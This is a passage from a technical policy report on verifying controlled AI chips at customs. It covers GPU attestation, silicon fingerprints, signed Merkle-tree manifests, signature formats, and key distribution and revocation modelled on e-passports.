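| Ampere, A100 | Separate microcontroller that checks whether firmware is still valid | Limited trial |
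| Hopper, H100 | Fused identity key and signed reports | Yes |
| Blackwell, B200 | Signed reports and encrypted links between GPUs | Yes |

The gap at Ampere matters for export control because the A100 is a controlled chip. It performs up to 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, just above the top limit of 4,800. The V100 and T4 fall below the limits. The A100 is still in use and on the second-hand market, but no widely available test for it appears to exist. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of the items in an attestation result, allows for Ampere as well as Hopper, and NVIDIA and Microsoft tried a partial version of confidential computing on Ampere in a private preview. This is little evidence that a customs procedure could rely on. A manifest could still list A100s by serial number, with a note that the officer cannot test them cryptographically.

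The evidence is better for Blackwell. Intel's attestation service supports the H100 and B200, both as single GPUs and in multi-GPU servers (Intel, 2026). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a joint check in which a remote party verifies signed reports from both the Intel processor and the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* infers from Nvidia's driver code that, from Blackwell onwards, a different security processor inside the GPU can start the control processor, but nothing public suggests that this changes the test for the officer.

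Certificates for newer equipment are also beginning to appear. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists identity certificates for a "VR NVL Switch Tray", presumably part of the Vera Rubin systems that follow Blackwell. A switch tray connects GPUs but contains none, so these certificates would help identify the rack but not the controlled chips in it.

Even a valid Hopper certificate may not identify the exact product. Nvidia's certificate chain includes a certificate for the GPU model, which could help an officer who suspects that someone has relabelled an older chip. But Nvidia has sold several products based on the same Hopper silicon, including the H100 and the slower H20 for the Chinese market. If the certificate identifies only the silicon, the officer also needs the maker's product record to know which export rules apply.

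### AMD, Google and Huawei

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features that a verification scheme would need. However, these features are not always in the AI chips themselves. For example, AMD's Epyc, a general-purpose processor often installed in the same server as AI chips, can sign reports with a key derived from secrets inside the processor, and AMD publishes the matching certificates. It is less clear what an outsider can verify on Instinct, AMD's line of AI accelerators.

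According to CNAS, Google uses hardware security to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Google has described one component, a security chip called Titan. It gives each Titan chip unique keys at the factory and records them in a database. But Titan identifies the machine it is mounted in, and Google designed the system for its own use. For a foreign customs officer to test a TPU, Google's AI chip, Google would have to provide a suitable test and a root key.

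Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, does not appear to offer outsiders a comparable certificate service for its Ascend AI chips. This would matter little to a scheme limited to American products, but it could in Malaysia, whose Directive may also cover some Ascend chips. An officer inspecting those chips would have only printed and electronic serial numbers.

Device identity is similarly uneven across the wider chip industry. In Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, engineers name two established foundations for it: IEEE 802.1AR, which standardises device identities and their certificates, and DICE, which derives keys from a device's secret and firmware, much as the H100 does. The article calls the industry's implementation of chip certificates "spotty, at best" and attributes this more to cost and weak incentives than to missing technology.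 An export rule requiring a working identity test would change those incentives, at least for the few companies that sell most controlled chips.

### Keys and fingerprints from the silicon itself

No two chips are physically identical, even when they come from the same silicon wafer. A circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF) can use the small differences to produce a key without storing it in fuses.

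One common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, depending on tiny differences between its transistors. Most cells settle the same way every time, but a few do not, and a key must be exactly right. The maker therefore measures the start-up pattern *w* once and chooses a random key. It encodes the key as a longer string *c* with an error-correcting code, which adds spare bits so that a decoder can repair mistakes. The chip then stores only

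*h* = *c* ⊕ *w*,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. At the next start the pattern is *w*′, slightly different from *w*. The chip calculates *h* ⊕ *w*′, which equals *c* except where *w* and *w*′ differ. If there are few enough errors, the decoder corrects them and recovers the key.

In a good design, a thief who reads *h* learns too little to work out the key, and the key does not exist while the power is off. The rest works as it does with a fused key, with the maker certifying the public half and the chip signing random numbers. A customs officer would not notice the difference between the two methods. Nvidia's public documents describe fuses.

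A physical fingerprint also relies on manufacturing differences, but contains no secret. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each of a GPU's processing units took to fetch data from memory. Any cloud customer can run the program without special access or the chipmaker's help. Over six hours at full load, the timings on one RTX 5090 varied by a median of 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025 percent of the average delay.

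The program also told two GPUs apart with 100 percent accuracy, but they were different models, an RTX 5090 with 170 processing units and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188. The paper acknowledges that this does not show that the program can tell apart two units of the same model, and it relies on earlier research for that. An officer who suspects that someone has swapped one H100 for another would need to tell apart units of the same model.

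The method looks more useful for checking what type of chip is in a server. Alpay and Alpay found no internal division in a V100, two groups of 66 processing units in an H200, and two groups of 74 in a B200. Reaching memory across the divide took about 30 extra cycles on both newer chips. A scan of the B200 took about 2.5 seconds, so inspectors could quickly detect a relabelled old GPU in a powered server.

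The fingerprint is much weaker proof of identity than a key, because anyone who has measured a chip could program a fake device to report the same timings. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents a relay, because the machine that replies would have different timings. That seems right only if the checker can be sure that the timings come from a real measurement. They acknowledge that the method is not tamper-proof against a host with physical control of the hardware, which a smuggler would have.

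### What a correct answer proves

A correct answer to a fresh number proves that something with access to the chip's secret key is answering now. Normally that means the genuine chip is present, but a dummy server could contain a hidden radio that relays the officer's number to the real chip elsewhere and returns its signature. If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, the round trip over fibre would add at least 25 milliseconds, which the officer's device might detect. If it were in the next warehouse, the delay would be too short to detect. Disconnecting the server from outside networks and testing it in a shielded enclosure would be a better defence.

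The answer covers only one chip, so a server with eight controlled chips needs eight tests, and the whole consignment in the example needs 240. It also cannot show who owns the chip, whether the buyer named on the licence is real, or where the aircraft will take it next. A stolen H100 produces the same valid signature as one on its way to a licensed customer, so those facts have to come from the manifest, the licence and a registry.

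Researchers have extracted secret keys from some processors, so a correct answer from a single chip is strong evidence of its identity but not proof. CNAS shares Scher and Thiergart's doubts about how well current chips would resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. A cheap device with an extracted key could impersonate the chip for as long as others trusted the chip's certificate.

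Extracting one chip's key would usually compromise only that chip, because each has its own key. To make 30 dummy servers pass a full test, a smuggler would have to extract 240 keys and build 240 devices that answer correctly. An extraction method that destroyed the chips would also destroy the goods the smuggler wanted to sell. A cheap method that left them working would be a far more serious problem, and a state with a good laboratory is more likely to find one than a trading company is.

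## What the manifest contains and how it is encoded

A chip's signature helps a customs officer only if a reliable manifest shows which keys to expect and which box to open. No published standard appears to define such a manifest for export control, so the format described here is an illustration that combines customs data standards, certificates proposed by the chip industry, and ordinary cryptography.

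Customs services also use "manifest" for a larger document. GS1 (2015), the standards organisation behind product bar codes, describes a cargo manifest as largely a list of the individual shipments on a ship or aircraft. In air freight, this is a list of air waybills. A signed chip manifest covers only one of those waybills.

*CHIPS R&D Semiconductor Supply Chain Trust and Assurance Data Standards Workshop*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that semiconductor industry participants at an April 2024 meeting wanted standard "provenance certificates" giving a component's manufacturer, place of fabrication and source of materials. An officer enforcing a licence also needs to know where the chip may go, so the manifest has to combine facts about the chip with facts from the licence and the shipping papers.

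### The fields

| Part | Field | Purpose | Already in customs standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Model | Shows which product the officer should find | Partly, as a goods description |
| Chip | Control classification | Shows which export rules apply | Yes |
| Chip | Hash of the public identity key | Ties the record to one piece of silicon | No |
| Chip | Printed serial number | Allows a quick check by eye | Partly, as a general identity number |
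| Container | Board number | Groups the chips on one baseboard | Partly, as a general identity number |
| Container | Server number | Shows which machine to test | Partly, as a general identity number |
| Container | Crate number | Shows which box to fetch | Yes |
| Container | Seal number | Helps to reveal whether someone opened the crate | Partly, for seals on freight containers |
| Consignment | Exporter | Names a company to question or prosecute | Yes |
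| Consignment | Consignee | Names whoever receives the goods | Yes |
| Consignment | End user | Names whoever will run the chips | Partly, as a general party entry |
| Consignment | Licence number | Leads to the government's permission | Yes |
| Consignment | Route | Shows whether the goods should be at this airport | Yes |
| Consignment | Transport document | Ties the list to one air waybill | Yes |
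| Consignment | Validity dates | Limit reuse of an old manifest | Partly, as general dates |
| Consignment | Manifest number | Lets customs find the file and mark it as used | Partly, as a reference to another document |

The last column draws on two standards. The World Customs Organization (WCO) Data Model is a dictionary of data elements for border paperwork, with rules for arranging them in electronic messages. GOVCBR is a United Nations message format that carries such data between traders and government agencies.

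Most of the consignment fields already exist in the WCO model. Nathan Associates' *ACDD Message Implementation Guide and Process Specifications* (2018) sets out how Southeast Asian countries could exchange export declarations. It matches the exporter, importer, licence, transport document and places of loading and unloading to numbered elements in version 3.5 of the model. One element gives the type of a classification code, and its definition lists export control codes as an example. But the guide recommends always putting the same value in that element, so a declaration that followed the guide could not mark 3A090 as an export control code.

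Traders may also leave an existing field empty. The Southeast Asian governments made 15 items of the shared declaration mandatory. The licence number, transport document and country of destination are optional, although an officer looking for diversion would want those three first. A manifest scheme would have to make them mandatory for controlled chips.

The classification field needs to hold more than one code, because the same server can fall under 4A090 in American law and 4U090 in Malaysian law. Each code should be recorded with the country whose list it belongs to. The manifest also needs separate fields for the end user and the consignee, because the consignee may be a distributor or a freight forwarder. In the example, the licence is for one Indonesian operator and one data centre, and the manifest should name both.

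Nothing in the existing standards suits the chip's key. The manifest stores a hash of the public identity key *D*:

*f* = SHA-256(*D*).

When the officer tests the chip, it returns *D* in its device certificate. The officer's device hashes *D* and compares the result with *f*. A 384-bit elliptic-curve key of the kind in the H100 normally takes 97 bytes, while *f* takes 32.

GOVCBR has an entry for goods identity numbers that a trader can repeat up to 99 times for one commodity, according to Stedi's *GOVCBR Government Cross Border Regulatory*, a software company's copy of the format. However, GS1's *Despatch advice message* (2016) limits each number in this type of entry to 35 characters. *f* exceeds that limit, since it takes 64 characters in the usual hexadecimal form and 43 even in a denser code that uses capital letters, small letters, digits and two symbols.

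Serial numbers are a smaller problem, because they fit in 35 characters and customs services already ask for them in some cases. New Zealand's *Customs Import Entry Rules* (gazette.howison.co.nz) require the serial number of used machinery if the importer knows it. New Zealand Customs takes those entries in an electronic message based on the WCO model, so a country can require serial numbers and still follow the international standard.

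A WCO member could request a new data element for the key hash. WCO's *Business guide* says the organisation adds an element only if it is critical to the member's needs and the information cannot be derived from an existing one. The hash should pass that test, but using a separate file would be quicker. The customs declaration would then need only the manifest number, which fits in the model's 35-character limit for a reference to another document. An exporter could also put a hash of the whole manifest in the model's authentication element, which holds up to 256 characters, so that nobody could later attach a different manifest to the same declaration.

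### From chip to consignment

The example consignment contains 240 chips on 30 baseboards, with one baseboard per server and one server per crate. Each chip's record lists the numbers of its board, server, crate and crate seal. Repeating these numbers adds a few dozen bytes to each record, but it lets an inspector find a chip from its record alone.

Suppose the officer picks record 43 at random. The packing details place its chip third on the board in server 6, in crate 6. Without them, the officer would know only that a chip with a certain key should be somewhere in four tonnes of machinery. The officer fetches crate 6, compares the seal and opens it. The manifest lists the eight identities that should be inside, so the officer can test the whole server without searching further.

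Software can also use the packing details to find some problems before anyone opens a box. It can check that every chip has exactly one place, that no key hash appears twice, that each board has eight chips and that the crate count matches the air waybill. If an officer finds a chip from server 12 in server 6, the chip is still on the list, but the manifest gives the wrong location for it. A factory technician may have swapped two boards after a failed test, or someone may have used parts from several real servers to build a few convincing fakes. The officer would have good reason to test more of the consignment.

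Customs data generally describes a shipment only down to the package. GOVCBR has a section for the components of a commodity, but its examples are chemical constituents, percentages and active ingredients, so a server exporter has no obvious place to say which processor is in which machine.

The electronics industry has a closer model. Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* describes a proposed chain of certificates that follows a chip through manufacture. The factory issues a certificate for the wafer or the die cut from it. The packaging company issues another that refers to the first, the board maker refers to the package certificates, and the final assembler refers to the board certificates. Someone with the completed server could follow these references back to the silicon. Tom Katsioulas of Archon Design Solutions, who explains the scheme, says that linking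 the certificates establishes custody and that passing on device IDs alone does not.

That chain ends when the server leaves the assembly line. A customs manifest would add the crate and the consignment. It could take the lower levels from the manufacturers' certificates if these existed, but according to the article, it is still unclear whether the industry will adopt them. Until then, the server builder would have to record which chips it put on which board, which it probably already does for warranties.

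Crates are easier because a common numbering system exists. GS1 recommends its Serial Shipping Container Code, an 18-digit number, for identifying individual transport packages. One entry can give the first and last numbers of a range, so the exporter could declare 30 consecutively numbered crates at once. The seal entry in SARS's *CUSCAR*, a South African cargo message, has room for the seal number and a code for who applied the seal (the carrier, customs, the shipper or the terminal operator). The chip manifest should include the same code, since a customs seal and a shipper's own seal are different evidence.

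The container levels vary by hardware. An NVL72 rack has 18 removable trays, so its records need a tray number and a rack number in place of a server number. Plug-in boards may travel in a crate without a server. A practical format would therefore let each record list as many containers as it needs, from smallest to largest.

### One signature for 240 records

Signing the whole list as one file is simplest, but the officer then needs the complete file to check the signature, even when looking up a single chip. The exporter also cannot show one record without showing all of them.

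Signing each record separately would solve this but create a worse problem, because a dishonest forwarder could omit records or add genuine ones from another shipment and every signature would still be valid. A hash tree (or Merkle tree) avoids both problems.

Let *r*<sub>*i*</sub> be record number *i* and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> a 16-byte random number, called a salt, that the exporter generates for that record. *H* is SHA-256, and ‖ again means that one piece of data follows another. The exporter's software first calculates a hash for each record,

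*L*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(0 ‖ *s*<sub>*i*</sub> ‖ *r*<sub>*i*</sub>),

and then joins neighbouring hashes *A* and *B* in pairs,

*P* = *H*(1 ‖ *A* ‖ *B*).

The 0 and 1 at the start distinguish the two kinds of hash, so nobody can present a joined pair as a chip record.

Pairing works most neatly when the number of hashes is a power of two, so the software adds 16 blank entries to the 240 records to make 256. Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, and after eight rounds only one is left. The tree is therefore eight levels deep, and the last hash is its root *R* (unrelated to a root key). The whole calculation takes 511 hashes, which an ordinary laptop completes in a few thousandths of a second.

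The signer then signs the consignment fields, the record count (240) and *R* together. Changing one digit of a serial number would change that record's hash and every hash above it, including *R*, so the signature would no longer match. Signing the record count prevents anyone from later claiming that a blank entry was a chip or that the list was shorter.

### Showing one record without the rest

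To prove that record 43 belongs to the manifest, the exporter supplies the record, its salt, and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. The officer's device then rebuilds the path to the root:

1. It calculates the hash of record 43 with its salt.
2. It joins the result with the hash of record 44, then with the hash that covers records 41 and 42, then with the one that covers records 45 to 48. The result covers all eight chips in server 6.
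3. It joins that result with five more hashes, each covering a larger part of the list, and obtains a root.
4. It checks that this root equals the signed *R* and that the signature is valid.

The proof contains eight 32-byte hashes, or 256 bytes in total. Proof size grows slowly with the size of the shipment. A list of 10,000 chips needs 14 levels, so a proof takes 448 bytes.

Because the records are in packing order, the exporter can also prove a whole server at once. The device hashes all eight records, joins the hashes, and then needs only the five hashes from step 3. The proof for eight chips is therefore 160 bytes, which is smaller than the proof for one. An officer who opens a server will usually want to check all eight, so this form is probably more useful.

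The neighbouring hashes do not reveal the records behind them. Without the salts, someone who already had a chip's certificate and could guess the chip's place in the packing order could write out the likely record, hash it and look for a match. A 128-bit salt makes such guessing infeasible, as long as the exporter reveals each salt only together with its record.

The officer must choose which record to see, because an exporter given the choice can always show the record of a chip that really is in the shipment. Since the total is signed, the officer can pick any number from 1 to 240, and the exporter has no excuse for failing to produce that record.

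A proof for one record also cannot show that a chip is absent from the list, or that the signer did not enter the same chip twice. Checking either requires the full list, so customs should receive the complete file. Partial disclosure would mainly help people with a narrower interest, such as a repair shop with one server or a later buyer checking where a chip came from. Participants in NIST's workshop also asked for selective disclosure, to control access to sensitive information. The discussion of law and cost covers companies' objections to sharing chip data at all.

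For a shipment of this size, the signer could use a simpler design and sign a flat list of the 240 record hashes, which takes 240 × 32 = 7,680 bytes. To show one record, the exporter would hand over the list, the record and its salt. Any phone can handle 7,680 bytes, so the tree is worth the extra programming only for much larger lists, or where the proof has to fit in a printed code or a small tag.

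### Three ways to package the signature

A signature needs a standard container so that the officer's software can identify the signed bytes, the algorithm and the signer's key. Three established formats are candidates.

| Format | Form of the data | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.509 | Binary certificate | Chip makers already use it for device certificates | A poor fit for a list of goods |
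| W3C Verifiable Credentials | Text (JSON) | Matches new standards for trade documents | Large files |
| COSE | Compact binary (CBOR) | Small enough for printed codes | People need software to read it |

X.509 is the usual format for web certificates, but 240 chip records would have to go in custom extensions that ordinary software ignores. A companion format, Cryptographic Message Syntax, can sign any file with a key from an X.509 certificate. It is mature but bulky, and it does not specify the signed file's format.

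Verifiable Credentials are signed digital documents that follow a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). UN/CEFACT, the United Nations body for trade facilitation and electronic business, is using them for a planned set of 36 trade documents, including commercial invoices and bills of lading. A credential's data is ordinary JSON, a text format that most business software can read, so a company can ignore the signature and still use the data. The WCO's model also supports JSON, which should make it easier to copy fields from a declaration.

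UN/CEFACT's rules require the issuer of a document to match the appropriate party named in it, which for an invoice is the seller. A chip manifest would need a similar rule, but deciding who should sign is harder for a list that a government means to enforce.

UN/CEFACT also says that anyone can verify a credential without contacting its issuer. This is true of the signature, but the checker still needs the issuer's public key. One common method identifies the issuer by a web address from which software downloads the key, so an officer in a cargo shed with no connection would need a copy in advance. There is also some doubt about how mature the format is. The UN Transparency Protocol recommends it for product passports, but the protocol's *Verifiable Credentials* describes the specification as suitable for pilot projects ahead of full production.

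COSE is a standard for signing data in CBOR, a binary format similar to JSON. CBOR stores a 32-byte hash as 32 bytes plus a short label, while JSON needs at least 43 characters and usually a longer field name. The European Union's COVID-19 certificates used COSE inside a printed code that a phone could check without a connection, which is close to what the officer needs. Nvidia's reference measurements for its devices also use a CBOR-based format, so at least one chip maker already has tools for working with CBOR.

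The best combination is probably X.509 for the keys of chips and signers, and COSE for the manifest. If customs services in the region adopt UN/CEFACT's documents, the manifest could instead be a Verifiable Credential in a COSE wrapper. W3C's standards allow this, but the file would be larger. Publishing two separately signed versions would be a mistake, because they could conflict and a court would have to decide which one counted.

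### Printed codes, radio tags and online files

How the manifest reaches the officer depends mostly on its size. This example assumes a chip record of 150 bytes that includes a 32-byte key hash. The record would also contain a 16-byte salt and about 100 bytes of names and numbers.

| Item | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
| 240 chip records of 150 bytes | 36,000 |
| Consignment fields, tree root and web link | 450 |
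| Proof for one record | 256 |
| Elliptic-curve signature, 256-bit | 64 |
| Elliptic-curve signature, 384-bit | 96 |
| Quantum-resistant signature, ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 |
| Quantum-resistant signature, ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 |
| Largest QR code, lowest error correction | 2,953 |
| Largest QR code, medium error correction | 2,331 |

The full list would need 13 QR codes of the largest size, which is 177 by 177 squares. Each code would be about nine centimetres wide if the squares were half a millimetre across. At the lowest level of error correction, a scratch or crease can easily make a code unreadable. Scanning all 13 in a warehouse would be possible but tedious.

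The consignment fields, the root and an elliptic-curve signature come to 450 + 64 = 514 bytes, which fit in a QR code about five centimetres wide with medium error correction. The exporter could print that code on the papers and keep the chip records in an online file. The officer's device would scan the code and check the signature offline. It would then download the 36,000-byte file, which is smaller than most photographs, calculate the tree and compare its root with the signed one. It would be better for the exporter to send customs the file when the aircraft leaves Taiwan, so that the officer has it before the goods land.

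Nobody has to trust the website, because the root will not match if someone alters the file. The device should still refuse links to unapproved addresses, because a smuggler can print a code that leads to a convincing fake page with a green tick. The website should also require a login, because thieves could use a public file to find out which crate holds $400,000 worth of equipment. For the same reason, the detailed code should go on the papers rather than on the outside of the crate.

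Some industry proposals would put chip records on a blockchain, a shared database that every participant keeps a copy of. Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions told Semiconductor Engineering that he had seen estimates of at least $100,000 for a factory to host its part. A manifest doesn't need a blockchain, because its signature already reveals any alteration and an ordinary web server can deliver the file.

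A typical shipping label with a long-range radio tag stores an identifier of 12 to 16 bytes and sometimes a few dozen bytes more, which is enough for a crate number. The short-range tags that phones can read commonly hold up to about 900 bytes, so one could carry the same 514 bytes as the printed code. Even specialised tags with 8,000 bytes could not hold the full list. For most shipments, a tag would only identify the crate, and the data would come from the file.

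Quantum-resistant signatures take up much more space. ML-DSA is a US standard for signatures that should withstand a large quantum computer. Its smallest version has a 2,420-byte signature, which brings the printed data to 450 + 2,420 = 2,870 bytes. That fits in the largest QR code with 83 bytes to spare, but only at the lowest error correction. The next version does not fit. Falcon, another method that NIST has selected, has signatures of about 670 bytes and would fit comfortably, but it is harder to implement safely. Alternatively, the exporter could print only the manifest number and put the signature in the online file, but the officer could not then check anything without a connection or a copy received in advance.

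The signer's ML-DSA-44 certificate is too large for one QR code even on its own, since it contains a 1,312-byte public key and a 2,420-byte signature. The officer's device would therefore have to store the certificates of known signers, which seems manageable as long as only a few dozen companies and agencies may sign.

An elliptic-curve signature looks adequate for the manifest for now. A manifest is valid for weeks, so an attacker would need a suitable quantum computer within that time, and the next shipment could use a new algorithm. But nobody can replace the elliptic-curve key fused into an H100. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could work out that key and build a device that answers in the chip's place, even if the manifest's signature is secure.

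## Who signs, and how the record stays true

A valid signature shows which key signed the manifest. How much an officer can rely on the manifest depends on what the key's owner knows about the goods and could gain by lying.

| Possible signer | Knows at first hand | Cannot vouch for | Possible gain from a false list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Each chip's model and public key | Which crate the chip is in months later | Extra sales |
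| Server builder | Which chips it put on which board | Anything after the crate leaves the factory | Extra sales, or cover for missing chips |
| Exporter | The buyer, the route and the transport papers | The contents of sealed crates, if it only resells them | The price of a diverted shipment |
| Licensing agency | The terms of the licence | The contents of any crate | Little money, but possibly a political or intelligence advantage |

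The exporter has the most to gain from a false list. A diverted shipment like the one in the example is worth $12 million, and a company founded a few weeks earlier has no reputation to lose. There is still good reason to make the exporter sign, because it is already legally responsible for the export declaration. A signed list is also strong evidence in court, since the exporter can disown it only by claiming that someone stole its key.

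If BIS signed every manifest instead, the officer would need to trust only one key. But BIS staff never see most of the goods and would have to copy the exporter's list, so a false list would end up with a government signature. Signing each shipment would also add work for a small agency. A Malaysian officer might also distrust a BIS signature, since US authorities have hidden trackers in shipments and could approve a suspicious one to follow it.

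### Each stage signs its own facts

A layered arrangement asks each party to sign only what it knows and to refer to the signed files of the earlier stages. It would work like this for the 240 chips:

1. The chip maker signs a device certificate *c* for each chip's public key.
2. The server builder signs a server record *b* for each machine. It contains the server number, the board number and the hashes of the eight device certificates.
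3. BIS signs the licence *ℓ* as a data file that names the exporter, the end user, the data centre and the maximum number of chips.
4. The exporter signs the manifest, which contains the consignment fields, the record count, the tree root *R*, the hashes of the 30 server records and the hash of the licence.

The last two signed files that concern the hardware are therefore

*b* = Sign<sub>builder</sub>(server ‖ board ‖ *H*(*c*<sub>1</sub>) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*c*<sub>8</sub>)),

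*M* = Sign<sub>exporter</sub>(fields ‖ 240 ‖ *R* ‖ *H*(*b*<sub>1</sub>) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*b*<sub>30</sub>) ‖ *H*(*ℓ*)).

The 31 extra hashes take 992 bytes. The printed code would grow from 514 to 1,506 bytes, which still fits in one QR code with medium error correction.

To list 80 chips that do not exist, an exporter would need 80 device certificates, which only the chip maker can sign. If the exporter named another end user, the manifest would not match the licence. BIS signs once, before the goods are packed, so it does not delay individual shipments.

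The protection is weaker when one company fills two roles. In the example, the Taiwanese builder is also the exporter, so a corrupt insider with access to both keys could falsify the description of the packing. The insider still could not invent a chip or alter the licence.

### Certificates from wafer to system

The chip industry's proposed certificate chain follows the same principle. Katsioulas explains in Semiconductor Engineering that the chip's designer would control the start of the chain. The designer would specify the certificate's contents, and the factory would issue wafer certificates under the designer's root key. For an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan, an officer would therefore need Nvidia's root key but not a list of factories. The packaging company would add its test results and, if the chip has a suitable security circuit, a statement linking the package number to the chip's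 key.

This chain could catch rejected chips, which a list compiled at the server factory might miss. Nitza Basoco of Teradyne, a maker of test equipment, told Semiconductor Engineering that customers had returned devices to her former employer that someone had picked up and sold after they failed a test somewhere in the supply chain. A rejected AI chip may still work well enough for a smuggler's customer. If the maker revokes its certificate, the next buyer can find out that it was rejected. Basoco also points out that later analysis of test data can turn a pass into a fail, so the maker must be able to revoke a certificate after a chip has passed.

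Most of this work is still at the stage of standards and workshops. In April 2024, SEMI first published T25, a standard for tracking chips on a blockchain after they leave the factory. Its Japanese committee approved a revision in March (SEMI, 2026). The broader T26, SEMI's *Specification for Electronic Supply Chain Traceability Using Distributed Ledger Technology* (2025), defines a system that the whole electronics supply chain could share. Neither standard gives the industry a working global chip ID. SEMI's chief technology officer, Melissa Grupen-Shemansky, told Semiconductor Engineering that nobody had yet developed a way to follow a chip from design to end of life under such an ID. The first task of SEMI's current project, called Phase 0, is to agree on what traceability is for.

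NIST held a workshop in January 2026 with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Intel and others. Lightman and colleagues report that companies were willing to agree on common standards, but few wanted to replace their internal systems with a universal one, and there was no consensus on who should pay. One group hoped to settle a minimum set of data within six months and listed a trial of it among its goals for 2028–2029. NIST planned to begin a prototype in 2026 and will probably hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027.

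NIST has also finished a general framework for manufacturing. *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, September 2026) describes how companies can use hashes to link records in separate databases, without a central store. The accompanying example software was still in final review when NIST announced the release in *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*.

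A customs scheme can start before the full chain of signed records exists. Nvidia's newer chips already have device certificates, and server builders could start signing server records now. The full chain would mainly add evidence of a chip's origin, while export control is mostly about its destination. Prabhu Jayanna of AMD, whose talk appears in SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026), wants independent reviewers to audit such records, which would help immediately. An auditor could visit a server factory, where the power and cooling needed to run the machines are available, test a random sample and compare the keys with the builder's records.

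### How an officer abroad learns which keys to trust

The officer in Kuala Lumpur has to check signatures from an exporter in Taiwan, an agency in Washington and a chip maker in California. Border officers face much the same problem with electronic passports, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has given them a working solution.

Under ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2021), each issuing state runs a single country signing authority. The authority's key signs certificates for document signers, who sign the data on each passport's chip. The passport carries its document signer's certificate, so a border post needs to hold only the country keys in advance.

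States can exchange those keys directly. ICAO lists diplomatic courier, email and download from a website among the methods. States can also use ICAO's Public Key Directory, which contains certificates, revocation lists and "master lists" (signed collections of country keys). Anyone can download the data manually for free, while members pay a fee and can automate their downloads. The directory opened in 2007 and had 110 participants by June 2026, according to ICAO (2026).

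ICAO tells the receiving state to confirm a new country key through a separate channel, since a forger could also send one by email. For example, an official could telephone a known contact at the foreign ministry and compare the key's hash.

A chip scheme could copy most of this. Each country would have one signing key, with which it certified its licensing agency and its approved builders and exporters. A second, much shorter list would hold the chip makers' root keys. In the example, the officer's device would follow three chains:

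- from Taiwan's country key to the builder and exporter
- from the US country key to BIS and the licence
- from Nvidia's root key to the chips

The exporter's certificate could travel with the manifest, as the signer's certificate does in a passport. An elliptic-curve certificate of about 500 bytes would bring the printed code to roughly 2,000 bytes, just within the limit.

Much of the hardware comes from Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations, so a directory run by a UN agency might be unable to list Taiwan's key. In that case, Malaysia and Taiwan would have to exchange keys directly. Each country with a key is also responsible for vetting companies, and a careless government could certify a shell company. Every customs service should remain free to inspect goods from such a country more often, or to reject its key.

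### A valid signature on a cloned chip

Passive authentication, the check of the signature on a passport's data, confirms that the issuing state wrote the data and that nobody has changed it since. It cannot detect a clone. Privacy by Design's *Passive Authentication (PA)* explains that the signature remains valid if an attacker copies all the data from a genuine passport to a blank chip. To detect the copy, the border system must test whether the chip holds a secret key that the genuine chip never releases. ICAO requires the signature check but leaves the test for clones up to the issuing state.

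Checking a manifest's signature is equivalent to passive authentication for e-passports. A genuine manifest shipped with dummy servers would pass the check, just as a cloned passport does. This is less of a problem at passport control because the officer also compares the traveller's face with the signed photograph. One H100 looks like any other, so a chip scheme should require challenge-response checks on at least a sample of the chips in each inspected consignment.

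ICAO also advises that a passport inspection system should show at least three outcomes: success, no working chip, and failure. A failed electronic check does not by itself make a passport invalid, and the officer then examines the document in other ways. A customs device should likewise distinguish a GPU that does not respond, perhaps because a cable is loose, from one that responds with the wrong key.

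### Revocation and stolen keys

ICAO requires each country's authority to publish a list of revoked certificates at least every 90 days, even if nothing has changed. After revoking a certificate, the authority must distribute a new list within 48 hours. A 48-hour limit is too slow for air freight, because an aircraft from Taiwan reaches Kuala Lumpur in about five hours. A thief with a stolen signing key could move a consignment before the new list arrived. Customs devices at large airports could fetch a new list every hour, and a device without a connection should show the officer how old its list is.

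Frequent key changes limit the damage. ICAO recommends using a document signer's key for no more than three months and replacing the country's key every three to five years. Certificates must stay valid after their keys are replaced so that officers can check older documents. If an exporter used each key for three months and each manifest was valid for one month, the key's certificate would have to last four months. A country key used for three years would need a certificate valid for three years and four months. Passports need much longer periods because many are valid for ten years, and so do device certificates, because a chip may change hands several times before someone scraps it.

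The consequences of a theft depend on which key it is.

A thief who stole an exporter's signing key could combine old, genuine server records with a new date and air waybill number, and sign the result. Revoking the exporter's certificate would stop this, but it would also invalidate genuine manifests for shipments already in the air. ICAO's rules similarly let a state revoke certificates but not individual signed documents. If exporters also had to register each manifest, customs could continue to accept those registered before the theft, because the thief cannot change the time at which the registry received a manifest.

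ICAO calls revoking a country's key "both extreme and difficult". All certificates signed with the key become invalid at once. The authority may use the compromised key one last time, to sign the list that revokes it. It must then distribute a new key and have every receiving state confirm it from scratch. ICAO therefore recommends keeping the key offline in a highly protected facility.

Someone who stole a chip maker's root key could certify chips that do not exist. The maker cannot change the keys fused into chips it has already sold, but those keys would still be secret. It could therefore use its production records to sign new certificates for the same chips' public keys under a new root. Until customs devices had the new root, officers could check each chip's public key against the maker's list of genuine ones.

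If someone extracts a single chip's key, the maker should revoke that chip's certificate. A stolen chip's certificate should remain valid, because its key still identifies it correctly and police will want to recognise it, but a registry should mark the chip as stolen.

### One manifest, two shipments

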